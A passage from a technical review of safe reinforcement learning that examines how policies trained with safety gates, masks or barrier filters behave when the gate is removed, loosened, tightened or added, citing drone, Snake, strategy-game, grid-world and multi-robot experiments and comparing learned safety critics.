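
- Filtering actions: the gate corrects unsafe proposals during training, and PPO stores the proposed action with the outcome of the executed one.
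- Penalising corrections: the reward falls by α times the squared size of the correction.
- Safe resets: each episode starts in a state from which the gate can find a safe path. If it can't find one, the program draws another starting state.

In the simulated task, the drone had five seconds to fly a figure-eight. The position limits were 5% smaller than the figure, so perfect tracking would have violated them. At each of the 250 steps, the drone earned a reward of up to 1 for being close to the reference point, so the maximum return was 250.

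They first tested every combination of the three changes with α = 1. Penalising corrections raised the return and reduced both chattering and training violations. Safe resets sped up learning, and filtering brought training violations close to zero. Combining all three gave the highest return. Each training step took about five times as long as in standard training, mainly because of the gate's computations, but the controller needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200.

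They then varied the penalties. The "safe" controllers in the table used all three changes. The standard controllers trained without a gate and received a penalty of β for each step in which they broke a limit. Each return is an average over five training runs and 100 starting points.

| Controller | Return with gate | Return without gate | Input rate of change, with gate | Training steps with violations |
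|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, β = 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| Standard, β = 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 10.0 | 78.0% |
| Standard, β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| Standard, β = 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| Safe, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| Safe, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Safe, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| Safe, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

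The standard controller (β = 0) trained without the gate and had no safety term in its reward. Adding the gate at evaluation lowered its return by 10%, and it chattered more than any other controller. Training with a violation penalty of β = 0.1, still without the gate, recovered almost half of that loss and cut the input rate of change by 71%. With β = 1, the return dropped again, and with larger values training didn't converge.

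The best safe controller, with α = 1, earned 7% more than the standard controller without a penalty, but less than 2% more than the best standard one. The standard deviations were around 14 points, so the smaller difference is weak evidence for training with the gate. The difference in training violations is much clearer. The few remaining violations occurred because the gate used soft limits, which penalize small violations instead of ruling them out, so that it could always find a solution. No controller broke a limit during evaluation with the gate on.

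Larger values of α consistently reduced chattering, but the return peaked at α = 1 and was 5% lower at α = 100. If the gate were exact, the best attainable return would be the same for every α, so the drop must come from imperfect learning or an imperfect gate. Exploration is a likely cause, since the figure-eight brings the drone up to its limits.

The controller with α = 1 clearly depended on the gate. It had the highest return with the gate but only 31.2 without it. The controller with α = 10 earned 3.4 points less with the gate, and its average return stayed the same when the gate was removed. However, its return without the gate had a standard deviation of 50 points, and every controller broke some limits without the gate. A designer who chose α by the gated return alone would pick the controller with α = 1 and overlook its dependence on the gate.

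Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also trained controllers in a more detailed simulation and flew each five times on a real drone, always with the gate on. The task was to fly a flat figure-eight twice in 15 seconds, and the maximum return was 375.

| Controller | Return | Input rate of change | Training steps with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, β = 0 | 263.5 | 237.3 | 47.7% |
| Standard, β = 1 | 311.7 | 143.8 | 14.3% |
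| Safe, α = 0.1 | 314.2 | 234.8 | 11.9% |
| Safe, α = 1 | 316.1 | 199.9 | 6.3% |
| Safe, α = 10 | 305.5 | 154.0 | 2.7% |

Adding the gate only at evaluation reduced performance more here. The safe controller with α = 1 earned 20% more than the standard one without a penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that the gate was more conservative on the real drone, so its interventions changed the task more. Even so, the gate's guarantee was weaker than in the simulation. The guarantee assumed a maximum model error of 0.0515, although they had measured errors of up to 0.1267 and treated the largest as outliers.

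The standard controller with β = 1 came within 1.4% of the best return and flew more smoothly than any of the safe controllers. On this simple task, a well-chosen violation penalty provided most of the benefit of training with the gate, but it led to more violations in the simulator.

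## Removing, loosening, adding or tightening the gate after training

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' best gated drone controller lost 85% of its return when they switched off the gate it had trained with. Engineers still have good reasons to change a gate, which may be stricter than the task needs or too slow. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) timed a gate that corrects the actions of a whole team of robots together. It took 0.3 milliseconds per step for three robots and 16.9 for twenty, a third of the time available between actions. Engineers also tighten gates after accidents, or add one to a policy that never had one. The optimality theorem for filtered environments covers none of these changes, because it assumes the same gate in training and deployment.

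### Three learners that lose their gate

Suppose three learners train on the three routes with a gate that replaces the shortcut with the road. The first receives an intervention penalty and proposes only the road. The second receives no penalty, so it values the shortcut and the road at 5.5 each and proposes each half the time. The third started with a high estimate for the shortcut and still proposes it every time.

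| Proposals | Return, gate on | Return, gate off | Crash probability, gate off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road only | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.001 |
| Half road, half shortcut | 5.5 | 2.75 | 0.0105 |
| Shortcut only | 5.5 | 0 | 0.02 |

With the gate on, all three learners take the road every time, so their results are identical. Without it, the second learner's crash probability is the average of the road's 0.001 and the shortcut's 0.02. That average is 0.0105, more than ten times the road's risk. In this example, raising the gate's threshold from 0.01 to 0.02 would have the same effect as removing the gate, because the shortcut's risk would no longer exceed the threshold.

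Loosening the gate can also leave a policy too cautious. Suppose the training gate had a threshold of 0.0005, so it blocked the road as well and made the agent wait. With an intervention penalty of 1, the agent learns that proposing the road is worth 0 and waiting is worth 1. If an engineer then raises the threshold to 0.01, the agent could earn 5.5 on the road, but it keeps waiting. A learner that credited only executed actions, and started with an estimate of 8 for the road, would take the road as soon as the threshold was raised. Such a learner never updates its estimates for blocked actions, which is dangerous if the gate is removed but helps here because the gate was too strict.

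### Two-player Snake

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct test of gate removal. The test used a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a snake wins by eating all the apples of its colour first or by cutting off its opponent. If the two heads collide, the game is a tie.

The learning snake chooses a corridor at every crossing. While it moves towards a crossing, the gate uses a model of the opponent to compute a risk for each corridor it could take next. The risk is the lowest collision probability that the snake can still achieve within a set number of steps. The gate blocks corridors whose risk is above a threshold, and the snake chooses among the rest.

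In the main experiment, the rewards encouraged reckless play: 10 for an apple, 100 for a win, −100 for a loss and −50 for a tie. The researchers trained deep Q-learning agents for 270,000 steps under four conditions. One agent had no gate, and another had a strict gate, with a threshold of 0.01, and learned nothing about the blocked corridors. The other two had an "informed shield", the paper's term for a gate that also gives the learner a reward of −100 for every corridor it blocks, whether or not the agent would have chosen it. One was strict and the other permissive, with a threshold of 0.5.

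Each trained policy then played 1,000 games without a gate and 1,000 with the strict one.

| Training | Reward, gate off | Wins, gate off | Reward, gate on | Wins, gate on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 78.13 | 870 | 95.97 | 913 |
| Strict gate | 39.06 | 698 | 93.26 | 906 |
| Strict gate, blocked corridors penalised | 60.28 | 776 | 97.50 | 919 |
| Permissive gate, blocked corridors penalised | 45.05 | 741 | 96.89 | 925 |

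With the gate on, the four policies performed almost equally well, with win counts from 906 to 925. None lost a game through a collision, so every loss happened because the opponent finished its apples first. Chance alone can move a win count of this size by about 18 in either direction, which is enough to cover that range.

When the agents were tested without a gate, the one trained without a gate did best. The agent trained with the strict gate and no penalties showed gate dependence, losing 58% of its average reward and winning 208 fewer games than with the gate on. All three gated agents had earned more than the ungated one during training, so a designer who compared only the training curves would have wrongly expected the ungated agent to do worst without a gate.

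Könighofer and colleagues found the same pattern in a more cautious agent, which got no reward for cutting off its opponent. They tested its policy without a gate every 10,000 steps, and the version trained without a gate again had the fewest collisions. Penalties clearly reduced collisions only when they came from the strict gate rather than the permissive one. The results for both agents appear to come from one training run per condition, so the exact differences could change with another run.

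### Why the penalties helped only in part

In the three-route example, a small penalty was enough in principle to make the learner drop the blocked shortcut. In Snake, the agent with the uninformative strict gate had 172 fewer wins than the ungated learner, and the penalty recovered 78 of them.

Könighofer and colleagues suspect that the penalty comes too early. It applies to a move that might lead to a collision several steps later, whereas an ungated learner gets its −100 when it collides. The greater distance between the penalised move and the danger may make the rule harder to learn.

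The definition of risk probably contributes as well, because a permitted action may be safe only if the gate also checks the next one. The gate lets the snake enter a corridor if it has one safe exit, even if every other exit leads to a collision. It then forces the snake to take the safe exit, which the snake has to find itself once the gate is removed. If the snake chose wrongly in one in twenty such corridors, it would make at least one mistake in 64% of games with twenty of them (1 − 0.95²⁰).

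A gated learner also lacks experience of what happens after a mistake. The gate penalizes only corridors that leave the crossings the snake visits, and the snake never reaches the positions behind a blocked corridor. An ungated learner has crashed from many such positions. When the gated learner makes its first error without a gate, it enters positions it has little training on and is then more likely to make another error.

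The strict gate also gives the same penalty of 100 for a corridor with a 2% risk as for a certain collision, so the penalty doesn't help the learner distinguish small risks from large ones. The permissive gate blocks fewer actions and so gives fewer penalties, which may be why its agent won only 43 more ungated games than the agent that had received no penalties.

### Removing a mask from a strategy game

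In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) got a milder result when they removed a mask after training. Their PPO agents played a simple real-time strategy game in which a worker harvests resources. To give a command, the agent must first select a map cell with a unit that can act, and the mask prevents it from selecting any other cell. On the largest map, only 2 of 576 cells contain such a unit.

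Their analysis shows exactly what masking does to a policy network. The network gives each action a score l, and the action's probability is

π(a) = exp(l_a) / Σ exp(l_b).

Masking replaces the score of an invalid action with a very large negative number, which makes its probability practically zero. The gradient with respect to the original score is then also zero. Suppose four actions each have a score of 1, and the agent takes the first and gets a return of 1. Without masking, the update direction is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). With the third action masked, it is (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33), so training never lowers the third action's score, however often the agent visits the state.

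Suppose training moves the three valid scores to 3, 0 and 0, while the masked score stays at 1. With the mask on, the agent picks the first action 91% of the time. Removing the mask lowers this to 81%, and the agent then picks the invalid action 11% of the time, more often than the two poor valid actions combined. A real network shares its parameters across states and actions, so the masked score can drift during training, but nothing in training pushes it in the right direction.

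With the mask on, the agents reached the full score of 40 on every map. The table shows their results without it, averaged over four random seeds. Each game lasted at most 200 steps.

| Map size | Return, mask on | Return, mask off | Selections of a cell without a valid unit, per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 150 |

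Huang and Ontañón conclude that agents trained with the mask can still behave usefully without it. These agents compare well with agents trained on penalties alone. On the three larger maps, no penalty between 0 and 1 per invalid action produced an average return above 1, because the penalty-trained agents learned to avoid invalid actions but hardly ever found a reward.

The unmasked agents could still score because an invalid command only wastes a step. On the 16 × 16 map, most of the agent's selections were invalid, but it still collected 17 points with the valid ones. If each of the 165 invalid selections had carried the shortcut's 2% crash probability, 96% of games would have included a crash. The results are therefore little guide to removing a gate that blocks dangerous actions, though they do show that a policy that works perfectly behind its mask can propose a very large number of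 blocked actions.

### Phasing out the gate while learning continues

The Snake and strategy-game policies had stopped learning by the time their gates were removed, but the agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) kept learning. These agents were trained with REINFORCE in six grid worlds, where they saw only part of their surroundings and had to reach a goal, catch an opponent or collect rocks while avoiding certain states.

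The gate masked unsafe actions for the first 1,000 of 5,000 episodes. The researchers then either switched it off or applied it with a probability p that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table gives the number of violations, averaged over the six grid worlds, with at most one violation per episode.

| Gate | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
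| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

Suddenly removing the gate led to violations in almost half of the next 4,000 episodes, but these agents still ended up safer than those that never had a gate. Carr and colleagues explain that a gated agent has already found the rare rewards for reaching the goal and retains some good decisions. In Snake, the ungated learner did better, probably because it could find apples and wins without help. In the grid worlds, random play so rarely reaches the goal that early guidance has a lasting effect.

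Phasing out the gate worked far better than removing it suddenly, probably because the agent can make mistakes without losing most of its episodes. Suppose an agent proposes ten blocked actions per episode, any one of which would end the episode if executed. After a sudden removal, every episode ends at the first such action, and the agent never reaches the goal. If the gate instead still blocks each action with probability p = 0.99, the agent completes about 90% of its episodes (0.99¹⁰) and can learn from the occasional failures which actions to drop.

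In the three-route example, phasing out the gate could at first teach the learner to propose the shortcut more often. If the gate replaces the shortcut with the road 90% of the time, proposing the shortcut is worth 0.9 × 5.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.95 on average. That is less than the road's 5.5, so phasing out breaks the tie in the right direction. But this average includes a crash that happens only once in 500 proposals. Until the first crash, the learner gets 6 when the gate intervenes and 10 when it doesn't, which averages 6.4 and makes the shortcut look better than the road.

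The method is therefore best suited to dangers that show themselves quickly. In one of the six grid worlds, a random ungated agent crashed after about 12 steps on average. The violations must also be tolerable, since the agent learns from them. Carr and colleagues recommend relaxing the gate mainly when it is too conservative and the states it guards against are unfortunate but not critical. After the gate was gone, their agents still had a state estimator, which uses a partial model of the grid to list all the states the agent might be in. A policy without either might do worse.

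### Training a policy to run without its gate

A designer can also plan for removal from the start. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, claim that a policy can absorb the gate's constraint during training and then run without it. Their gate uses a control barrier function h, which here measures the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall. If v is the agent's velocity, the gate requires

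∇h · v ≥ −αh,

which means that the agent may approach an obstacle no faster than α times the distance that remains. With α = 1 per second, it may approach at 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, but only at 0.5 from half a metre. The gate projects any faster proposal to the nearest permitted velocity.

The training reward contains two penalties for the same proposal:

min(∇h · v + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1.

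The first penalty grows with how far the proposal exceeds the speed limit. The second grows with the distance between the proposed velocity v and the executed velocity v_safe, but its value never falls below −1. Both penalties shrink as the proposal gets closer to the safe action set, like the squared intervention penalty and unlike the flat −100 in Snake.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on a point that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table shows the share of 1,000 random test environments in which it succeeded.

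| Training | Success, gate on | Success, gate off |
|---|---|---|
| Gate and penalties | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Gate only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalties only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

As in Snake, the agent trained with a gate and no penalties did worse without the gate than an agent trained without one. Adding the penalties removed most of this dependence on the gate, but the failure rate still rose from 1.0% to 7.3% when the gate was removed.

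The penalties appear to account for nearly all of that improvement. With the gate removed, the agent trained with both the gate and penalties did only 0.8 percentage points better than the agent trained with penalties alone, a difference that chance could easily produce in 1,000 environments. The gate made more difference when random disturbances affected the motion, with success rates of 91.7% for the agent trained with both and 87.6% for the agent trained with penalties alone. It also prevented violations during training, which penalties alone can't do.

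The researchers then trained a humanoid robot in simulation and ran it without a gate in the real world. It steered around obstacles even when its commands would have led to a collision, and it climbed steps 0.3 metres high that a policy without the barrier terms failed to climb. These demonstrations show that the approach can work on real hardware, but they don't give a failure rate.

Gadipudi and colleagues retested the method in simulations with several robots crossing the same space. Each robot controls its acceleration, senses only what is nearby, and has to reach the opposite side of a circle. The table shows results for three robots and four obstacles with the gate off, over 300 episodes for each method. SAC is the actor-critic algorithm from the car experiments.

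| Training, always with the gate on | Episodes with a collision | Robots that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| SAC with barrier penalties | 44.0% | 11.4% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 99.9% |
| SAC with distillation | 0.0% | 95.4% |
| Implicit Q-learning with distillation | 0.0% | 93.4% |

The barrier penalties cut collisions by more than half, but the robots hardly reached any goals, even with the gate back on. In a crowded crossing every route comes close to something, so the penalty discourages all of them. Penalties that were harmless for one agent in an open space thus failed in a crowd, both with and without the gate. Gadipudi and colleagues implemented this baseline themselves with a different learning algorithm from the original, so a version tuned by its inventors might do better. With a single robot, their results were close to the original claim, with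 collisions in at most 4% of episodes.

The paper's own method addresses the two gaps that gated training leaves. Implicit Q-learning estimates values only for executed actions and never takes the maximum over all possible actions, so a blocked action can't rank highest because of an untested estimate. This alone reduced collisions from 98.3% to 8.0%.

The policy still lacks experience near collisions. To provide it, the researchers generate artificial states in which robots are close to each other or to an obstacle and moving towards it. For each state, they compute how the gate would correct a simple goal-seeking controller, and train the policy to imitate the corrected action. The robots never have to visit these states, so training stays free of collisions. This step, called distillation, eliminated the observed collisions with either algorithm. The share of robots reaching their goals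 fell slightly, but it was only 95% in these scenes even with the gate active.

A theorem supports the method for robots that control their velocity directly. If the policy never exceeds the gate's speed limit by more than ν, the robot never enters the safety margin around an obstacle by more than ν/α. With ν = 0.1 metres per second and α = 2 per second, that is 5 centimetres, so a margin wider than that would absorb the errors. For robots that control their acceleration, the bound has an extra term that can use up most of the margin, and the evidence for the method is experimental.

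That evidence is strong within limits. Policies with local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 episodes across six settings, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.17%. Policies that sensed the whole scene collided in 7% to 8% of episodes in the most crowded setting. When the researchers ran the three-robot policy on sixteen robots in a new scene, 7% of episodes had a collision, compared with 100% without distillation. In 17 of 18 flights with real quadrotors, every drone reached its goal without contact. The artificial states have to resemble those the robots encounter later, and a larger team encounters states that a three-robot gate never labelled.

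### Adding or tightening a gate

A stricter gate can't make an accurate gate-and-policy pair less safe, but it can make the policy much less useful. Suppose the agent has a fourth route, a detour with a reward of 4 and a crash probability of 0.0004. Its value is 4 − 500 × 0.0004 = 3.8, so an agent with the original gate still prefers the road. Tightening the threshold from 0.01 to 0.0005 blocks the road. The old policy keeps proposing the road, so it has to wait and earns 1, while a retrained policy takes the detour and earns 3.8.

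The total loss of 4.5 has two parts. The stricter limit accounts for 1.7, because the best permitted route is now worth 3.8 instead of 5.5. The other 2.8 comes from the mismatch between the policy and its new gate, and retraining recovers it.

Changing the fallback can also recover the detour without retraining. If the agent has learned the value of every route and the gate lets it choose again among the permitted ones, it picks the detour. This works for a single choice, but earlier decisions may still be wrong because the agent values reaching these routes as if the road were still open.

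The Snake agent that trained without a gate did almost as well when given one afterward as the agents that had trained with gates. With the strict gate on, it scored 95.97, at most 1.5 points below those agents and 18 points above its own score without a gate. The Snake gate masks corridors, so the agent could fall back on its own second choice. It had also already learned to avoid most collisions, so the gate had fewer to prevent. In the same table, an agent whose gate was tightened after training, from a threshold of 0.5 to 0.01, won 925 of its gated games, the most of any agent.

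An earlier experiment in the same paper seems to contradict this. Two simple Q-learning agents, whose only input was the distance to the next apple, played 100 games each. The agent trained with the gate won 96, and the one trained without it won 54. Könighofer and colleagues write that they kept the gate in place for this test. If they did so for both agents, the one that got the gate only after training won 42 fewer games than the one trained with it.

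The wording is ambiguous, however, and the gate may have stayed on only for the agent that had trained with it. The first version of the study, *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020), reports the same percentages as a comparison of "shielded" and "unshielded" learning in the execution phase, which suggests that the second agent played without a gate. The set-up also suggests this. An agent that knows only the distance to an apple can't learn to avoid the other snake, so one would expect it to collide often without a gate. If both agents had a gate, they should play much alike, since both steer towards the nearest apple. The figures of 96 and 54 are therefore poor evidence of how much adding a gate late hurts performance.

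Adding a gate after training did more harm in other studies. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' standard drone controller lost 10% of its return and chattered when they added a gate. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared agents that had a gate during training with agents that got one afterwards, repeating each condition ten times. The agents trained with a gate did better, which the paper attributes to their learning a nearly optimal strategy for that gate, whereas a policy trained without one may rely on unsafe actions that the gate then overrules. The study also tried different rules for choosing the replacement action, including one that follows the agent's own Q-values.

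Adding an inaccurate gate after training can make a policy less safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) added several learned gates to existing policies, including one trained to imitate 200 safe demonstrations. Without a gate, this policy succeeded safely in 52% of runs, failed in 44% and left 4% unfinished. The paper's own gate changed 38% of its actions and reduced failures to 15%, but unfinished runs rose to 28%, so safe successes increased only to 57%. With a different gate, which changed 9% of the actions, failures rose to 51%. A correction can move a policy trained only by imitation into situations its demonstrations didn't cover.

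Training a policy with a gate doesn't protect it from later changes to the gate. *Turning Safety into Competence* describes robots that learn strategies to avoid unnecessary overrides. Which overrides are unnecessary depends on which actions the gate blocks, so a stricter gate may constantly override a robot that has adapted to a looser one.

### Testing with the gate on and off

These results are a reason to evaluate every policy twice from the same starting states, once with the gate on and once with it off. If a failure could cause real damage, the run without the gate should take place in a simulator. A large drop in return or safety when the gate is off shows that the policy depends on it.

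Both runs should also record how often the gate would change the proposed action. In the example at the start of this section, the three learners all have a gated return of 5.5, but their intervention rates are 0%, 50% and 100%. If a gated run contains no interventions, the policy would have behaved identically in that run without the gate. Even a low intervention rate can affect most runs. At one intervention per 100 steps, 87% of 200-step runs contain at least one, if the interventions are independent. After the first step where the gate would have intervened, an ungated agent may be in a state it has never seen. Masked agents never trigger an intervention, so the log has to record what they would have chosen without the mask.

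To find false blocks, an engineer can replay each blocked proposal in a simulator, follow it with the safest behaviour available, and count how often harm results. A block was false if the rate of harm is within the intended limit. The simulator must be more accurate than the gate's model, because a simulator built on the same model will repeat the gate's errors. Many justified blocks mean the policy has not learned the constraint and needs correcting, while many false blocks are a reason to loosen the gate and then check the policy for timidity.

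Before changing the gate, developers can also run the logged proposals through the new version to see how many it would block. In the detour example, if the log is full of road proposals, this check would show before deployment that the tightened gate would stop the agent every time. The forecast becomes less reliable after the first changed action in a run, because the agent then visits different states from those in the log.

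These tests can still miss timid policies and rare crashes. A policy that always waits earns 1 with the gate on or off and never triggers an intervention, so only a comparison with another policy shows that it is timid. If a policy completes n runs without a crash, its true crash probability could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below the tightened threshold of 0.0005 would therefore take about 6,000 runs without a crash.

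## Using one safety estimate for both the gate and the learner

Whether a block is false depends on what the agent would have done after the blocked action. For example, a careful driver can safely enter a bend at a speed at which a reckless driver would crash. Many gates must assume something about this later behaviour because they estimate Q_cost(s, a), the expected future harm after action a in state s, and block the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Without discounting, Q_cost is the probability of a crash if a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else has a cost.

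If the training objective includes a risk penalty, the learner needs a safety estimate similar to the gate's, so a designer may use the same one for both. This keeps the gate and the learner consistent, but any error in the estimate affects both.

### What the agent does next

The gates in *FAITH* and the Snake experiments assume that the agent will act as safely as possible after the action being checked. Other gates assume that a fixed backup policy takes over, or that the agent continues with its current learned policy. Assuming the safest continuation gives the lowest estimate of harm for every action, since neither a backup policy nor a learned one can be safer. At the same threshold, gates that make this assumption therefore block the fewest actions.

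Suppose a drone can fly through a tunnel or around it. Going around is safe and earns a reward of 1. In the tunnel, the drone can fly slowly, which is safe and earns 3, or fast, which earns 10 but has a crash probability of 0.05. The learned policy currently flies fast 80% of the time. A backup controller would turn the drone around in the tunnel, with a crash probability of 0.005. The gate's threshold is 0.01.

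| Assumed behaviour in the tunnel | Crash probability after entering | Gate's decision on entering |
|---|---|---|
| Safest possible: fly slowly | 0 | passes |
| Backup policy: turn round | 0.005 | passes |
| Current policy: fast 80% of the time | 0.04 | blocks |

Now suppose the gate estimates risk under the safest continuation, while the learner evaluates its own current policy with a penalty of 500 per crash. The gate lets the drone enter, because it can still block fast flight later. The learner values entering at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 − 0.04 × 500 = −11.4, so the drone goes around and earns 1 instead of the 3 it could earn by flying slowly. Both risk estimates are correct, because the gate's 0 is the risk if the drone flies slowly and the learner's 0.04 is the risk if it flies as it does now.

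Q-learning would avoid this disagreement because its update assumes the best later action, which here is slow flight. Other learners can resolve it with practice in the tunnel, but if the gate also uses the current policy's risk, it blocks the entrance and the drone never gets that practice. Such a gate also changes whenever the policy does, which violates the fixed-gate condition in Oh and colleagues' convergence claim. However, it does predict what the agent would do without a gate.

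### SAILR and the backup policy

The gate that Wagener and colleagues use, which compares each proposal with a fixed backup policy μ, is part of an algorithm called SAILR. It blocks an action if

A(s, a) = Q_cost(s, a) − Q_cost(s, μ) > η,

where Q_cost(s, μ) is the risk if the backup policy acts immediately. The difference A is the action's advantage, which in this case means its added risk, and η is the permitted margin.

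A threshold on Q_cost alone works badly in states where the backup policy offers little protection. If a gust has left the drone with a 60% chance of crashing under the backup policy, a threshold of 0.01 may block every action and hand control to that same policy. The advantage rule still allows any action that is no riskier than the backup. Similarly, Könighofer and colleagues generally set the Snake gate's threshold relative to the lowest risk available in the state, so at least one action is always allowed.

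The advantage rule also makes it possible to add up the risk over a whole run:

risk of gated policy = risk of μ + E[A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + …].

With η = 0, none of the added terms is positive on average, so the gated agent is no more likely to fail than the backup policy. The backup policy only has to be safe from the starting state. With a positive η, the sum of the added terms can be as large as η/(1 − γ).

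The learner never sees the gate's risk estimate, only the penalty and the end of the episode when the gate intervenes. A policy that never triggers the gate chooses only actions within the margin, and the same sum limits its risk after the gate is gone. For an intervention penalty of 1, Wagener and colleagues prove that without the gate

failure probability ≤ Q_cost(start, μ) + (η + σ)/(1 − γ) + ε.

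The failure probability is discounted, and ε is again the gap between the policy's return and the best return in the modified task. The new term σ bounds how far the estimate for one step can fall below the value implied by the next step's estimates.

With γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies η and σ by 100, so small errors matter a great deal. If an otherwise valid estimate is off by up to 0.001, σ can reach about 0.002, which adds 0.2 to the bound. In the experiments, η was 0.08 for one gate and 0.2 for another, so the middle term alone was at least 8 for the first and 20 for the second. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound is uninformative for those gates, and the evidence for them comes from the measurements.

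In one experiment, Wagener and colleagues rewarded a point robot for moving fast around a circle of radius 5. The robot had to stay within 2.5 of the circle's vertical centre line, so the rewarded path led out of the safe area. The backup policy braked to a stop. They built three gates, one from neural networks trained on ten million examples, one from an exact model and one from a model with the wrong mass. With ten runs each, all three gave higher returns, safer deployed policies and fewer training violations than CPO and two Lagrangian methods.

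The other experiment used the running robot described earlier, with eight runs per method. SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer training violations than the same baselines, and its deployed return was comparable to CPO's. Some of this advantage probably came from prior knowledge, because SAILR's gates had a model or a large set of precomputed outcomes, while the baselines had to learn during training what was dangerous.

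Wagener and colleagues also varied the intervention penalty on the running robot. Larger penalties made the deployed policy safer but lowered its return. Any nonzero penalty was enough for the agent to learn safe behaviour with the gate that planned 16 steps ahead, but the penalty had to be relatively large with the gate that looked one step ahead. This fits the explanation that the one-step gate sometimes left no permitted action.

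### Learned safety critics

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses one safety critic for both the gate and the learner. The critic is a learned estimate of Q_cost, here the probability of failure under the current policy. To choose an action, the agent samples up to 100 candidates from its policy until it finds one whose estimated risk is below a threshold. If none qualifies, it takes the candidate with the lowest estimated risk. The policy update uses the same critic through a Lagrangian, so the learner also gives up some reward to lower the estimated risk.

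The threshold is (1 − γ)(χ − V), where χ is the permitted failure rate and V is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, χ = 10% and V = 4%, the threshold is 0.0006. If V exceeds χ, the threshold is negative and no candidate qualifies.

To keep errors on the cautious side, Bharadhwaj and colleagues add a term to the critic's training loss:

α(E[Q_cost(s, recorded action)] − E[Q_cost(s, policy's action)]).

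Minimising this term lowers the estimates for recorded actions and raises them for actions the current policy would choose. An action that the policy favours but has rarely tried therefore looks dangerous until the data show otherwise.

In five simulated domains, the method reduced catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods. It can't prevent all of them, because the critic learns to recognize failure only from examples of it. The method's theoretical bound is likely to be loose in long tasks, because one term grows with the size of the policy update and contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for γ = 0.99.

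*Recovery RL* (2020) trains a task policy on the task reward alone and uses a separate recovery policy to take over when a violation is likely. The method learns where violations occur from existing data before task training begins. In six simulated domains, it outperformed five methods that train one policy for both task and safety. It traded violations against successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently in simulation and 3 times more efficiently on a physical robot. These results are for the two policies working together, so they don't show whether the task policy had learned to be safe by itself.

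*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) also separates the two objectives. A task agent and a safety agent learn from the same environment at the same time, each with its own store of transitions. The paper's "gating mechanism" sorts this training data and does not check actions. It stops sending data to the safety agent once the system becomes unsafe, while the task agent continues to the end of the episode.

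The action gate uses the safety agent's Q-values, which score each action as if the safest possible actions follow it. The safety agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each safe step and receives a penalty of 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)) if it enters an unsafe state at step t. Dividing by γᵗ cancels the discounting that would otherwise shrink the penalty for later failures. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 100 at the start and about 273 after 100 steps. In theory, a state then has a positive value exactly when the agent can still stay safe, so the gate's threshold should be 0.

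Sue and colleagues tested the gate on a simulated car that had to reach a goal in a square area. The shortest route passed through a forbidden circle. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Method | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 46.38 | 1.7% |
| Risk-sensitive policy optimisation | 13.37 | 85.5% |
| Large penalty for unsafe states | −2.10 | 100% |
| Lagrangian method | 2.84 | 100% |
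| Task policy with gate | 7.08 | 100% |

The gated car earned the most reward among the methods with no violations. Sue and colleagues set the gate's threshold to 67.38 after trying different values. The gap between 67.38 and the theoretical threshold of 0 suggests that the learned values were far from exact, or that the gate was stricter than necessary.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses one model of the environment for both the gate and the learner, but under different assumptions about later behaviour. The model is a Gaussian process, which gives a range of uncertainty with each prediction. The gate simulates the proposed action followed by a fixed backup policy. It allows the action if the whole range of predicted states stays within the limits and ends in a region where the backup policy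 can keep the system safe indefinitely.

The learner trains on short runs in the same model, following its own policy with no gate, so it can try dangerous actions without causing damage. If a simulated run becomes unsafe, it ends and yields no further reward. The table compares the result with a Lagrangian version of PPO at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Return, gate | Safety, gate | Return, Lagrangian PPO | Safety, Lagrangian PPO |
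|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a steep hill | 91.3 | 100% | 73.2 | 88.4% |
| Balancing a pole at a target speed | 30.7 | 100% | 171.0 | 81.1% |
| Navigation, harder obstacle | 22.9 | 100% | 34.2 | 0% |
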